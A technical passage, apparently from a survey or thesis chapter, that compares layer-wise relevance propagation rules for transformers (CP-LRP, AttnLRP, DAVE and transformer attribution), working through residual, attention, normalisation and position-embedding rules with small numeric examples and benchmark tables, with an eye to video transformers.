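Every block contains two additions, one after attention and one after the MLP. Passing the full relevance to both branches would double the total at each addition, multiplying it by $2^{24}$, or about 17 million, in a 12-block model. An equal split, as in attention rollout, would keep the total but ignore how much each branch contributed.

The working rule treats the addition as a linear layer with two inputs, each with a weight of 1. For each number in the token $z'_i = z_i + o_i$, where $o_i$ is what attention adds,

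$$R(z_i) = \frac{z_i}{z_i + o_i}\,R(z'_i), \qquad R(o_i) = \frac{o_i}{z_i + o_i}\,R(z'_i).$$

The shares become very large if the branches nearly cancel, as elsewhere with the basic rule. Transformer attribution, a method from 2021, rescales the branches to limit this. Computing the rule through gradients involves no division, so it cannot divide by zero, but the large opposing relevances remain.

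### Attention output and values

The output matrix $W_O$ is linear and follows the same rules as the MLP's linear layers. Below it, each head computes a weighted sum of values, $s_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$. With the weights fixed, this is also a linear layer, and the basic rule gives

$$R(v_j) = \sum_i \frac{\alpha_{ij}\,v_j}{s_i}\,R(s_i),$$

computed separately for each number in the vectors.

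Consider a single number in one token, and let $W_O$ leave it unchanged. The residual value is 1 and the attention output is 1, so the sum is 2, and suppose its relevance is also 2. Each branch receives 1. The attention output came from two other tokens with weights 0.75 and 0.25 and values 2 and −2:

$$0.75 \times 2 + 0.25 \times (-2) = 1.5 - 0.5 = 1.$$

The first token therefore receives 1.5 and the second −0.5. Together with the 1 on the residual branch, the total is still 2. The second token lowers the output, although the attention weights alone would make both tokens appear to support it.

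Ordinary gradients give a different total. Doubling all the tokens doubles the values, but it also quadruples the attention scores $e_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt d$, because both the query and the key double. Higher scores make the softmax more selective, which changes the output again. Ali and colleagues derive the size of the error. For attention without biases, and leaving out the normalisation, it comes to

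$$\sum_j R(z_j) = \sum_i R(s_i) + 2\sum_i \mathrm{Cov}_i(e_{i\cdot}, v)\cdot\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial s_i}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Cov}_i$ is the covariance between scores and values, with the attention weights of token $i$ as probabilities. Conservation fails whenever this last term is nonzero, which is likely because the same tokens determine both the scores and the values. In the example, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 require a score difference of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, and the covariance is 0.82. Gradient times input would send 2.65 through the attention branch instead of 1. A head with a strong covariance can thus receive far too much or far too little weight in the map.

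*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) states that fixing the attention weights sends all the relevance to the values and none to the attention weights, queries or keys. A token can still receive relevance through its value and its residual connection. The rule only uses weights that the model has already computed, so it works the same way whether attention covers a window or a single frame.

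The value projection $W_V$ comes next and is linear, so the epsilon or gamma rule applies again. Combining the weighted sum and the projection into a single step leaves the result unchanged under the basic rule but not under alpha-beta, because the positive part of a product of matrices is not the product of their positive parts. *Playing the Network Backward* uses alpha-beta on the combined step in ViT-B/16. The maps scored 0.711 for how well they located the object, compared with 0.624 when the whole attention block used ordinary gradients.

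### Layer normalisation

As noted earlier, gradient times input adds up to almost zero below a normalisation layer. Ali and colleagues give the exact loss. If $x$ is the token, $y$ its normalised version and $\eta$ the small constant that prevents division by zero, then

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \frac{\eta}{\eta + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\,\sum_i R(y_i).$$

With a variance of 1 and a typical $\eta$ of $10^{-6}$, only about a millionth of the relevance gets through, so almost all the relevance that reaches the input comes through the residual connections.

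The problem is most extreme for a token with only two numbers. The token (5, 1) has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. Ignoring the tiny effect of $\eta$, it becomes (1, −1), as does every other token whose first number is larger than its second. The slopes are therefore zero, and gradient times input assigns no relevance to either number.

The working rule treats the standard deviation as a constant, so the layer only subtracts the mean and divides by 2. Suppose the normalised numbers have relevances of 2 and −1. The basic rule then assigns 1.25 to the input 5 and −0.25 to the input 1, and the total is still 1. The layer's learned scale and shift are treated as another linear step, and the shift absorbs some relevance, as any bias does.

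In a vision transformer, layer normalisation uses the mean and standard deviation of the numbers inside each token, although Ali and colleagues describe them as running across tokens. This step can therefore move relevance between a token's numbers but not to another patch.

Achtibat and colleagues derive the same treatment of the scale from a Taylor expansion around zero, leaving out the constant term. The result depends entirely on the expansion point, since expanding around the token itself gives the near-total loss described above. Expanding around zero also approximates the layer poorly. With $\eta = 10^{-6}$, the slope at zero is about a thousand times steeper than the actual scaling of a token with variance 1, and the rule works only because LRP rescales the shares afterwards. As with the earlier deep Taylor rules, the derivation is weak evidence that the map is faithful. A better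 argument is that the rule restores conservation and does well in tests.

### Patch and tubelet embeddings

Below the first block, each token is the sum of a projected patch and a learned position vector. If the backward pass continues to the pixels and ignores the position vector, part of the relevance disappears, as Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, prove. Their rule is the one for residual connections. With $E_i$ for the projected patch and $P_i$ for the position vector,

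$$R(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{P_i + E_i + \epsilon}\,R(z_i),$$

and the patch receives its share in the same way. If a number in the token is 3, of which 2 comes from the patch and 1 from the position, a relevance of 3 splits into 2 and 1.

If a map needs only one number per token, propagation can stop at the sum, as Ali and colleagues do, which avoids the problem. The token's relevance then includes the position's share. Separating out that share can be useful for video, because some models assign high relevance to the first frames regardless of their content. It would indicate how much of this relevance comes directly from a frame's place in the clip, but not how much the later layers add.

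Bakish and colleagues tested their rules on the image transformer DeiT and on language models and report better results than with AttnLRP alone. In their example images, the relevance of the positions covers more of the object and is less fragmented. But they add up only the positive relevances in the final map, so the map doesn't conserve the score even though the rules do.

Many newer models use rotary position encoding, which rotates the queries and keys instead of adding a vector to the tokens. Positions then affect the output only through the attention weights, so they receive no relevance when those weights are held fixed.

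The patch projection is a linear layer whose inputs are pixels, so the bounded rule from convolutional networks applies to it. A tubelet's projection has separate weights for each of its frames, so propagating relevance down to the pixels can show how it differs between those frames. The class token is not computed from pixels, so any relevance that reaches its initial vector stays there, and the patches' total relevance falls short of the score by that amount.

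### Running the rules and testing them

These rules need no custom backward pass if the linear layers use the basic rule. Deep learning libraries have a function, usually called "detach", that makes the backward pass treat a number as a constant. One applies it to the attention weights, the standard deviation and GELU's factor $\Phi(u)$, then computes gradient times input as usual. Detaching these values doesn't change the model's output. Setting all biases to zero, as Arras and colleagues suggest, makes the conservation check on the code exact.

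Ali and colleagues measured conservation on two models, one for the sentiment of film reviews and one for handwritten digits. The digit model was a Graphormer, a transformer for graphs, which received each digit as a graph of small image regions. With both the attention weights and the normalisation fixed, the total relevance stayed close to the model's output. Ali and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to biases, though the activation function's ordinary gradient could also contribute. With gradient times input, the digit model's total relevance was almost anticorrelated with its output.

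They then tested the maps on nine datasets of reviews, tweets, dialogue, molecules and digits. Starting from an empty input, they added tokens or graph nodes from most to least relevant and tracked the probability of the correct class. The table gives the area under the resulting probability curve for five of the datasets, where higher is better.

| What the backward pass holds fixed | Reviews (SST-2) | Reviews (IMDB) | Emotion in tweets | Molecules (BACE) | Digits |
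|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (gradient times input) | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.652 | 0.646 | 0.942 |
| Attention weights | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.675 | 0.645 | 0.942 |
| Normalisation | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.735 | 0.702 | 0.947 |
| Both | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.750 | 0.707 | 0.948 |
| Attention rollout, for comparison | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.554 | 0.653 | 0.358 |
| Random order, for comparison | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.516 | 0.624 | 0.324 |

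Fixing both the attention weights and the normalisation gave the best result on all nine datasets, but most of the gain came from fixing the normalisation. Fixing only the attention weights made the result slightly worse on IMDB and BACE. Once the normalisation was fixed, also fixing the attention weights added at most 0.015.

A second test removed the least relevant tokens first and measured the squared change in the model's output, so lower was better. On SST-2, this error fell from 2.10 with gradient times input to 1.78 with fixed normalisation, and to 1.56 when the attention weights were also fixed. Fixing the attention weights made more difference here than in the first test. The method was also faster, taking 0.012 seconds per explanation on SST-2 compared with 0.017 for gradient times input, because the backward pass has less to compute.

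Arras and colleagues independently tested the rules on language models, using about 28,500 sentences in which the verb has to agree with its subject. They explained why the model preferred the singular or plural verb and checked whether one of the two most relevant tokens belonged to the subject. With the attention weights, normalisation and GELU factor fixed, this was true for 69% of sentences with BERT and 74% with a small GPT-2. For gradient times input, the figures were 29% and 26%, and the GPT-2 result is no better than chance.

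None of these tests used a video transformer. The conservation argument still applies to video transformers because it depends only on the operations in the block, but the methods may rank differently there.

### Averaging over altered inputs

*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola et al., 2026) arrives at nearly the same rules by a different derivation. It writes each layer of a vision transformer as $F(X) = L(X)\,X + B$, where $B$ is a bias and the matrix $L(X)$ depends on the input. This matrix contains the attention weights for attention, the scale for normalisation, and the factors $\Phi(u)$ for GELU. The layer's derivative has one part from the matrix itself and another from how the matrix changes with the input. DAVE drops the second part, which amounts to CP-LRP with the unchanged-relevance rule for GELU and the basic rule everywhere else.

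DAVE then adds a step that CP-LRP lacks. Wróbel and colleagues found that the map from a single pass often shows a grid that follows the patch boundaries. To suppress it, they alter the image slightly, compute the combined matrix $W$ for the altered version, and undo the shift or rotation. They repeat this 50 times, average the results and multiply by the original image:

$$\text{DAVE}(X) = \mathbb{E}\big[\tau^{-1}\big(W(\tau(X + \xi))\big)\big] \odot X.$$

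Here $\tau$ is a random combination of a flip, a rotation of up to 20 degrees and a shift of up to a tenth of the image, and $\xi$ is random noise. The attention weights stay fixed within each pass but differ between passes, so the average reflects some of their variation. However, conservation no longer holds, because the averaged matrix doesn't belong to the original image.

One test used 500 grids, each with four ImageNet pictures of different classes, and measured the share of positive relevance that fell on the picture of the target class. With ViT-B/16, DAVE reached 60.2%, compared with 58.4% for AttnLRP and 32.7% for gradient times input. With the newer DeiT III, DAVE reached 65.8% and AttnLRP 53.8%. On ordinary pictures with a box around the object, transformer attribution did better than DAVE on ViT-B/16, with 80.8% of the relevance inside the box compared with 78.6%. The comparison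 left out plain CP-LRP, so we can't tell from it how much of DAVE's advantage comes from averaging.

For video, the alterations would need to be chosen more carefully. In Something-Something, a left-right flip can turn one class into another, such as pushing an object from left to right into pushing it from right to left. Averaging over flips would then combine explanations of two different movements. Fifty passes per clip also take a lot of compute for a model with thousands of tokens.

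### What the fixed weights leave out

With the weights fixed, the map shows what attention carried to the output, but not why the weights had those values. *Playing the Network Backward* describes its maps as explanations of the network given the attention pattern that occurred.

The two-token example shows how much this can matter. The tokens' relevances were 1.5 and −0.5. Each equals the drop in the output if we removed that token's contribution and kept the other token's weight fixed. In the real model, the softmax would give the remaining token all the weight. Without the first token, the attention output would be −2 and the sum would drop from 2 to −1. Without the second, the sum would rise to 3. The leave-one-out scores are therefore 3 and −1, twice the relevances.

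The query can matter even more, yet it receives no relevance. If a different query had swapped the two weights, the attention output would have been −1 and the sum 0 instead of 2, so the entire output depended on the query. If an earlier block built that query from a third token, such as a patch showing a hand, that patch receives no relevance for directing attention to the object the hand is about to push.

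This gap may be especially important for motion. A model can detect movement by comparing a patch with patches in other frames, and a transformer could naturally make that comparison in the product of queries and keys. A relevance map computed with the attention weights held fixed would credit the content retrieved from the other frames but not the comparison that selected it.

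## Whether relevance should pass through the attention weights

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, sends relevance through the attention weights as well as the values. Part of each attention output's relevance goes back through the softmax to the queries and keys, so a patch can receive relevance for directing attention elsewhere. In the rest of the block, AttnLRP uses much the same rules as CP-LRP, which holds the attention weights fixed. It adds rules for products and for the softmax.

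### Splitting a product

An attention output is a sum of products, each an attention weight times a value. AttnLRP divides the output's relevance among the products in proportion to their size, as the basic rule does, and then splits each product's share equally between its two factors. If $r$ counts the numbers in a value vector, and leaving out the small stabiliser,

$$R(\alpha_{ij}) = \tfrac12 \sum_r \frac{\alpha_{ij}\,v_{jr}}{s_{ir}}\,R(s_{ir}), \qquad R(v_{jr}) = \tfrac12 \sum_i \frac{\alpha_{ij}\,v_{jr}}{s_{ir}}\,R(s_{ir}).$$

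Achtibat and colleagues justify the equal split in two ways. First, in a Taylor expansion of a product around its actual values, each factor's slope times its value equals the whole product, so the two terms add up to twice the product, and halving them restores the total. Second, Shapley values give the same split, because the product is zero if either factor is zero. The Shapley argument assumes that a weight can be removed without changing the others, but attention weights sum to 1, so lowering one raises the others.

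In the previous section's example, the weights 0.75 and 0.25 and the values 2 and −2 gave an attention output of 1, which had a relevance of 1. The products are 1.5 and −0.5. After the equal split, the values receive relevances of 0.75 and −0.25, and so do the weights.

### The softmax rule

The relevance of the weights has to pass through the softmax to reach the attention scores $e_{ij}$. AttnLRP expands the softmax around its actual input. Raising a score by a small amount raises its own weight at the rate $\alpha_{ij}(1-\alpha_{ij})$ and lowers every other weight $\alpha_{ik}$ at the rate $\alpha_{ij}\alpha_{ik}$. Multiplying these slopes by the score and by each weight's relevance per unit of weight, and adding up the results, gives

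$$R(e_{ij}) = e_{ij}\Big(R(\alpha_{ij}) - \alpha_{ij}\sum_k R(\alpha_{ik})\Big).$$

Scores of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ and 0 produce the weights 0.75 and 0.25. The weights' relevances sum to 0.5, so the first score receives a relevance of 1.10 × (0.75 − 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.41. The second score receives no relevance because it is 0.

An attention score is also a sum of products, each a number from the query times a number from the key. Relevance divides among these products as before, and each product's share splits equally between the query and the key. The query and the first token's key therefore each receive about 0.21 of the 0.41. Relevance then passes through the linear layers $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to the tokens. The table compares the results, ignoring biases and the residual connection.

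| Method | First token | Second token | Token that issued the query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| AttnLRP | 0.96 | −0.25 | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| Gradient times input | 2.32 | −0.5 | 0.82 | 2.65 |

The leave-one-out scores of the first two tokens were 3 and −1. CP-LRP's scores have the same ratio here, but only because the two values are equal and opposite. Setting the query to zero would make both attention weights 0.5 and lower the output by 1. AttnLRP therefore gives the query relevance with the right sign, but much smaller than this change in the output.

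Arras and colleagues show that AttnLRP, like CP-LRP, needs no custom backward pass. They write every product as the sum of two identical halves and detach one, which halves the gradient but leaves the output unchanged. The softmax needs no modification, because its rule is gradient times input for that layer. In their tests, this implementation was 1.8 to 2 times as fast as the original AttnLRP software on BERT and about 1.6 times as fast on a small Llama 3.2.

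### Where relevance is lost

In the example, 0.5 of relevance enters the softmax and 0.41 leaves it. Achtibat and colleagues assign the missing 0.09 to a hidden bias. They argue that a softmax has something like a bias because it produces equal weights, not zeros, when all its inputs are zero. The bias takes 0.54 from the first weight and −0.46 from the second, so the net loss is small only because these larger amounts nearly cancel.

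Earlier versions of LRP for transformers avoided this loss, for example by passing each weight's relevance directly to its own score. The second score would then receive −0.25 despite being zero, and the next step would divide by zero. Losing some relevance is clearly better than the numerical instability this can cause. On the language model LLaMA 2, two of these earlier rules produced relevances as large as $10^{15}$, while those from AttnLRP and CP-LRP stayed between −4 and 4.

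But the loss can be much larger than 0.09. If the first token has nearly all the weight, the softmax barely responds to changes in the scores, so almost no relevance reaches them. The output is then 2, the values receive 1, and the other 1 is lost. This happens when a query and key match so well that they determine what the token reads, which is when one would most want to credit them. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point out that the values still receive their half. For a softmax at the classifier's output, where there are no values to receive relevance, they suggest softening the softmax first.

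Half the relevance also disappears if both values are 2. The weights then have no influence on the output, and the softmax rule correctly assigns no relevance to the scores. But the values receive only half of the output's relevance, even though they account for all of the output. The residual connection has no such loss, so the attention branch appears to contribute less than it did. The loss can compound with depth, and content that passed through attention in three successive blocks may keep only an eighth of the relevance it would have had with the weights held fixed.

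### Attention scores have no natural zero

Adding 1 to both scores leaves the weights at 0.75 and 0.25, because a softmax depends only on the differences between its inputs, but it changes the relevances from 0.41 and 0 to about 0.79 and −0.375. Subtracting $\ln 3$ from both original scores moves all the relevance from the first score to the second. The relevances sum to 0.41 in all three cases.

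The rule measures each score from zero, which has no special meaning for a softmax. Adding the same constant to every score in a softmax can change their relevance without changing the model's behaviour, so the relevance of a single attention score is hard to interpret.

Whether this affects the final map depends on where the extra 1 comes from. If it comes from a constant bias in the keys, the bias absorbs the extra relevance under the basic rule, and the tokens' relevances don't change. If it comes from a feature both tokens share, such as the same background, the extra relevance stays on the map. The first token's key gains about 0.19 and the second's loses the same amount, even though removing the shared feature from both tokens wouldn't change the attention weights.

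### Results on images and text

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP in 2024 on an image classifier and three language models. For ViT-B/16 and LLaMA 2, the table gives the area between the two removal curves described in the previous section, and a larger area is better. For the other two models, it gives the share of questions for which the most relevant token was part of the correct answer in the text.

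| Method | ViT-B/16, images | LLaMA 2, film reviews | LLaMA 2, next word | Mixtral, questions | Flan-T5, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 56% | 60% |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 91% | 94% |
| CP-LRP | 6.06 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% | 91% |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% | 94% |

AttnLRP came first or tied for first in every column. It improved on CP-LRP by about 40% on LLaMA 2 and by far more on Mixtral. However, Mixtral has additional softmax layers that choose between groups of feed-forward layers, which also multiply activations together. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the Mixtral gap to this complexity, so it is weak evidence about attention. LLaMA 2's feed-forward layers multiply activations too, which may explain part of the gain there.

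ViT-B/16 has none of these extras, and AttnLRP led CP-LRP by only 2% on it when both methods used the gamma rule. As the previous section showed, CP-LRP gained far more than 2% from switching to that rule, so the choice of rule for the linear layers mattered more than the treatment of the attention weights. Achtibat and colleagues themselves recommend bypassing the softmax in standard vision transformers when speed is a priority. Video transformers such as TimeSformer and ViViT have similar blocks, although attention across frames might make the attention weights more important.

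Arras and colleagues later compared the methods on their test of verbs and subjects, with mixed results. The scores below are the share of sentences in which one of the two most relevant tokens belonged to the subject.

| Model | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 68.8% | 77.5% |
| BERT-large | 56.0% | 64.1% |
| GPT-2 small | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 82.3% | 77.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 69.0% | 88.4% |
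| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 74.7% | 88.5% |

They could not explain why the ranking reverses on GPT-2, given how similar the architectures are. The best method on both GPT-2 models was ALTI-Logit, which also treats the attention weights as constants. On BERT-base, the plain size of the gradient did as well as AttnLRP. These results don't clearly show that either treatment of the weights is right in general.

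### Equal functions with different explanations

An attribution method satisfies implementation invariance if it gives the same explanation for any two networks that compute the same function. You and colleagues prove that AttnLRP's product rule violates this requirement, using the example 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a program starts by multiplying 2 by 3, the rule splits the output's relevance of 24 equally between the intermediate result, 6, and the factor 4. It then splits the intermediate result's share of 12 equally between 2 and 3, so the three factors receive (6, 6, 12). If the program starts by multiplying 3 by 4, they receive (12, 6, 6). Yet every factor has a leave-one-out score of 24 in both programs, since setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.

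To test how much this matters in a trained model, You et al. removed the softmax from a small attention network that classifies handwritten digits. Without the softmax, the network can multiply the queries by the keys first or the keys by the values first and get the same output. They compared the two versions using the same weights. AttnLRP's maps for the two had a correlation of 0.79 with each other, and their correlations with the leave-one-out scores were 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated gradients gave identical maps for both versions, but their correlation with the leave-one-out scores was −0.37, so invariance alone doesn't make a method accurate.

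A standard transformer applies the softmax between these two multiplications, so a program can't regroup them. The experiment therefore shows a weakness in the product rule but doesn't measure how serious it is in ordinary attention.

You et al. tested ordinary attention separately, using a BERT model on short film reviews from SST and longer ones from IMDB. They masked each token in turn to get its leave-one-out score, and also removed tokens in order of relevance.

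| Measure | SST, AttnLRP | SST, CP-LRP | IMDB, AttnLRP | IMDB, CP-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with leave-one-out (higher is better) | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Most relevant removed first (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.22 | −2.64 | −3.02 |
| Least relevant removed first (higher is better) | 0.88 | 1.00 | 3.72 | 3.73 |
| Difference between the two removal tests (higher is better) | 0.83 | 0.79 | 6.36 | 6.75 |

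CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did on SST, but the two methods nearly tied on IMDB. You et al. suggest that words in longer reviews are more strongly correlated, which would shrink the difference. On SST, AttnLRP did better when the most relevant tokens were removed first, which also gave it the larger difference between the two removal tests. On IMDB, CP-LRP was ahead on every measure, though sometimes only slightly. By contrast, AttnLRP had a clear lead on LLaMA 2 with reviews from the same dataset.

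They blame the softmax rule for much of the disagreement with leave-one-out. A first-order expansion describes small changes, but removing a token is a large change that can have a strong effect even where the slopes are small. To find where the errors arise, they switched individual layers of BERT from AttnLRP to CP-LRP. On SST, switching the middle and later layers improved agreement most, with peaks around layers 6 and 10 of 12. AttnLRP could be the better choice in the earlier layers. However, each switch removes both the softmax rule and the equal split between weights and values, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the error comes from each.

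Agreement with leave-one-out is also a limited standard. When You and colleagues removed tokens in the order of their leave-one-out scores, the difference between the removal tests was 0.78 on SST and 3.14 on IMDB, lower than for either LRP method. Two words that carry the same evidence both get low scores, like the gesture repeated in two frames in the first section, so they stay in the text too long.

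You et al. also acknowledge that their study covers only one toy example, one simple attention network and BERT, and compares only a few LRP rules. They add that masking a token may produce an input unlike the training data. They offer no finished remedy, but suggest that treating a larger part of the attention block as one unit might reduce both problems.

### What to include for a video

The best reason to pass relevance through the attention weights is that they control how information moves between tokens. Because AttnLRP includes them, it can assign relevance to the comparisons between frames that CP-LRP leaves out. It also assigns relevance to individual queries and keys, which helps when studying a particular attention head.

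The argument against passing relevance through the attention weights is that AttnLRP divides this credit somewhat arbitrarily. It measures scores relative to zero, which has no special meaning here. It also halves the values' share even when the weights don't matter, and loses the most relevance where attention is most decisive. The plain image transformer gained very little from it. For a similar video transformer, CP-LRP with the gamma rule is a sensible starting point, and AttnLRP can provide a second map. If a patch has relevance only in the AttnLRP map, one can test it by replacing the patch's query while keeping its value. If the class score barely changes, the additional relevance is probably an artefact of the rules.

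### Relevance for positions and for time

Attention weights also depend on where tokens are. Bakish and colleagues treat each input as a token paired with its position, and assign relevance to the position separately. For learned position vectors, they use the addition rule described in the previous section. These vectors received 17% of the relevance in the tiny version of the image transformer DeiT, 22% in the small version and 9% in the base version.

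Including positions improved some results but not others. When Bakish and colleagues removed the least relevant parts of an image first, all three sizes of DeiT stayed more accurate with their maps than with AttnLRP's, by about 4 points on average for the predicted class. When they removed the most relevant parts first, their maps did worse than AttnLRP's in three of six comparisons. Their maps matched the outlines of objects slightly better, but that is evidence only of plausibility.

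For models with rotary encoding, such as LLaMA, Bakish and colleagues treat the rotation as a factor in a product and give it half the relevance of the rotated query or key. In one of their tests, on film reviews with LLaMA 2, a map of positional relevance alone scored 0.771, compared with 0.779 for AttnLRP and 0.796 for the two combined. They take this as evidence that positions carry a significant part of the signal.

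The equal split is a simpler explanation. It always gives a rotation as much relevance as the query or key it acts on, whether or not the position matters. A map of position relevance is then largely a copy of the relevance that reaches the queries and keys, so it will highlight important words anyway. The share that positions receive also depends on how the program calculates the attention score. If it rotates both the query and the key, positions receive half of the score's relevance. If it rotates only the key, by the difference between the two positions, the score is the same but positions receive a quarter.

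The gains also depend on counting only positive relevance in the final map, separately for each layer. Without this step, Bakish and colleagues' method fell below AttnLRP on three of four measures for LLaMA 2 on film reviews. However, counting only positive relevance can assign relevance to a position that has no effect. If the extra 1 in the earlier softmax example came from a position bias on both scores, the bias's relevances would be 0.375 and −0.375. These correctly sum to zero, but counting only the positive one gives 0.375.

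Bakish and colleagues did not test video models. If a video model adds separate vectors for a patch's position in the frame and its time, the addition rule can give each vector its own relevance, which can then be summed frame by frame.

These figures need careful interpretation, because part of a time vector may have nothing to do with time. Suppose one number in the time vector is 1 in the first frame and 3 in the second. Replacing these with −1 and 1 and adding 2 to the bias of the patch projection produces exactly the same tokens, but the relevance of the first frame's time vector changes sign. Shifting the time vectors to average zero over the clip, and adding their original average to the bias, would at least make the figures comparable between models.

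High relevance for a time vector isn't evidence that the model uses motion. The model could use the vector only to discount title screens, without comparing frames. To check whether timing matters, one can swap the time vectors of two frames, leave their images in place, and measure how much the class score changes.

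## Transformer attribution: combining relevance with attention gradients

Video papers that cite LRP or deep Taylor decomposition for a transformer often refer to a different method, transformer attribution. Chefer, Gur and Wolf developed it for image and text models in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), which they presented at a conference in 2021. The method runs LRP backward through the network but keeps only the relevance that reaches the attention weights. It then multiplies this relevance by the attention gradients and combines the blocks as attention rollout does. Karim and Wildes (2023), in *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation*, call the method Total Relevance Propagation and group it with LRP. Eshghi and colleagues describe it as relevance propagation that aims to preserve total relevance. Both descriptions fit the backward pass, but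 preserving total relevance there doesn't mean the values in the final map add up to the class score.

### The backward pass

LRP normally starts from the class score. Transformer attribution starts from a vector with a 1 for the chosen class and a 0 for every other class, so the total relevance is 1 whether the score is 2 or 20.

In the linear layers, the method applies the z-plus rule to inputs of either sign, so only positive contributions receive relevance. Suppose a neuron has inputs 2, −1 and 1, with weights 1, −3 and −4. The contributions are 2, 3 and −4, so the first input receives 40% of the relevance, the second 60% and the third none. The version for ReLU networks, which keeps only positive inputs with positive weights, would assign all the relevance to the first input and none to the second, although the second contributed more.

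### Additions and matrix products

The residual connections use the basic rule, and Chefer and colleagues show how this can go wrong. Let one branch of an addition carry $e^a$ and the other $1 - e^a$. The sum is always 1, and if its relevance is also 1, the branches receive

$$R^u = e^a, \qquad R^v = 1 - e^a .$$

At $a = 5$ these are about 148.4 and −147.4. They still add up to 1, so they would pass a conservation check. If the first branch leads down to another addition of the same kind, the relevance there reaches about 22,000.

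Their remedy rescales each branch. Write $\Sigma^u$ and $\Sigma^v$ for the branches' totals over all tokens, and $\Sigma$ for the total that arrived from above. Then

$$\bar R^u_j = R^u_j \cdot \frac{|\Sigma^u|}{|\Sigma^u| + |\Sigma^v|} \cdot \frac{\Sigma}{\Sigma^u},$$

and likewise for $v$. In the example, the branches now receive about 0.502 and 0.498. Chefer and colleagues prove that this keeps the overall total and that each branch's total lies between zero and $\Sigma$.

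The drawback of the second property is that a branch with a negative total ends up with a positive one, because the formula reverses the sign of every relevance value in that branch. If a residual branch contributes 3 and attention contributes −1, the basic rule divides a relevance of 2 into 3 and −1. After rescaling, the shares are 1.5 and 0.5, so attention appears to support an output that it lowered.

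The bound also applies only to each branch's total relevance. Suppose the branches carry (100, −99) and (−99, 100), and each of the two elementwise sums has a relevance of 1. The basic rule gives the branches these same values as relevances. Each branch has a total of 1, so the rescaling changes nothing, and the large opposing values pass to earlier layers.

The rescaling halves the relevance of each factor in the product of attention weights and values, the same equal split that AttnLRP later adopted.

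### From relevance to a map

The backward pass leaves a relevance $R(A_\ell^h)$ for every attention weight in every block $\ell$ and head $h$. An ordinary backward pass supplies the gradient $\nabla A_\ell^h$ of the class score with respect to the same weights. The method multiplies the two entry by entry, sets negative products to zero, averages over the $H$ heads and adds the identity matrix for the residual connection:

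$$\bar A_\ell = I + \frac1H \sum_{h=1}^{H} \big(\nabla A_\ell^h \odot R(A_\ell^h)\big)^+, \qquad C = \bar A_L\,\bar A_{L-1} \cdots \bar A_1 .$$

The attribution map is the class token's row of $C$, without the class token's own entry. For an image, one reshapes this row into the patch grid and enlarges it to the image's size.

In the two-token example from the earlier sections, a token has a residual value of 1 and an attention output of 1, which comes from weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on values of 2 and −2. We take their sum, 2, as the class score. The starting relevance of 1 divides into 0.5 for each branch. The attention branch's 0.5 is split equally between the values and the weights, which gives the weights relevances of 0.375 and −0.125. Their gradients are 2 and −2, so the products of gradient and relevance are 0.75 and 0.25.

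The second token lowers the score, but its product is also positive because its weight has negative relevance and a negative gradient. In a real block, each weight multiplies a vector of values, so relevance and gradient can differ in sign. But two negatives still give a positive product, so setting negative products to zero doesn't reliably remove evidence against the class.

The map doesn't split the class score among the tokens either. The token's row, including the 1 from the identity matrix, sums to 2, which happens to equal the score. If the classifier's output doubled, the score would be 4 but the row would sum to 3, because the gradients would double while the relevances stayed the same. Relevance adds up to 1 at each layer of the backward pass, but the map uses only the part at the attention weights, rescales it by gradients and drops the negative products. Multiplying the matrices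 then changes the totals.

Multiplying the maps across blocks is also hard to justify as a way of tracing influence. In a 12-block model, the gradient in block 3 already measures an attention weight's effect on the score through blocks 4 to 12. Multiplying by the maps of those blocks counts their influence twice.

In practice the effect may be small. In a later paper, Chefer and colleagues note that multiplying by gradients usually makes the entries added to the identity small. If those entries summed to 0.01 per row in each of 12 blocks, paths through a single block would contribute 0.12 in total, and paths through two blocks would add only about 0.007. The product would be close to a sum of the blocks' maps, with much less mixing between blocks than in rollout.

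### Results on ImageNet

Chefer and colleagues tested the method on ViT-Base, an image transformer with 12 blocks, using the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They masked 10% to 90% of the pixels in order of relevance and measured the area under the accuracy curve. They also compared the relevance maps with outlines of the objects in 4,276 images. The baselines included Grad-CAM, which weights a late layer's features by their gradients.

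| Method | Most relevant removed first (lower is better) | Least relevant removed first (higher is better) | Overlap with object outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer attribution | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |
| – with attention weights instead of gradients | 18.23 | 52.88 | 59.88 |
| – last block only | 18.01 | 52.43 | 59.93 |
| – one block near the input only | 27.33 | 37.42 | 39.06 |
| LRP, stopped at the last attention layer | 19.64 | 50.49 | 57.94 |
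| Attention rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 55.42 |
| Raw attention, last block | 23.99 | 45.55 | 46.37 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 40.82 |
| LRP down to the pixels | 41.94 | 43.49 | 32.89 |

Transformer attribution scored best on all three measures, but it beat rollout by only about one point when the least relevant pixels were removed first. The overlap with outlines measures plausibility, so the two removal tests are better evidence of faithfulness.

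The ablations show that no single component accounts for the result. Using only the last block, which removes the product over blocks, worsened the deletion test score by about one point, as did replacing the gradients with attention weights. Using only a single block near the input was far worse.

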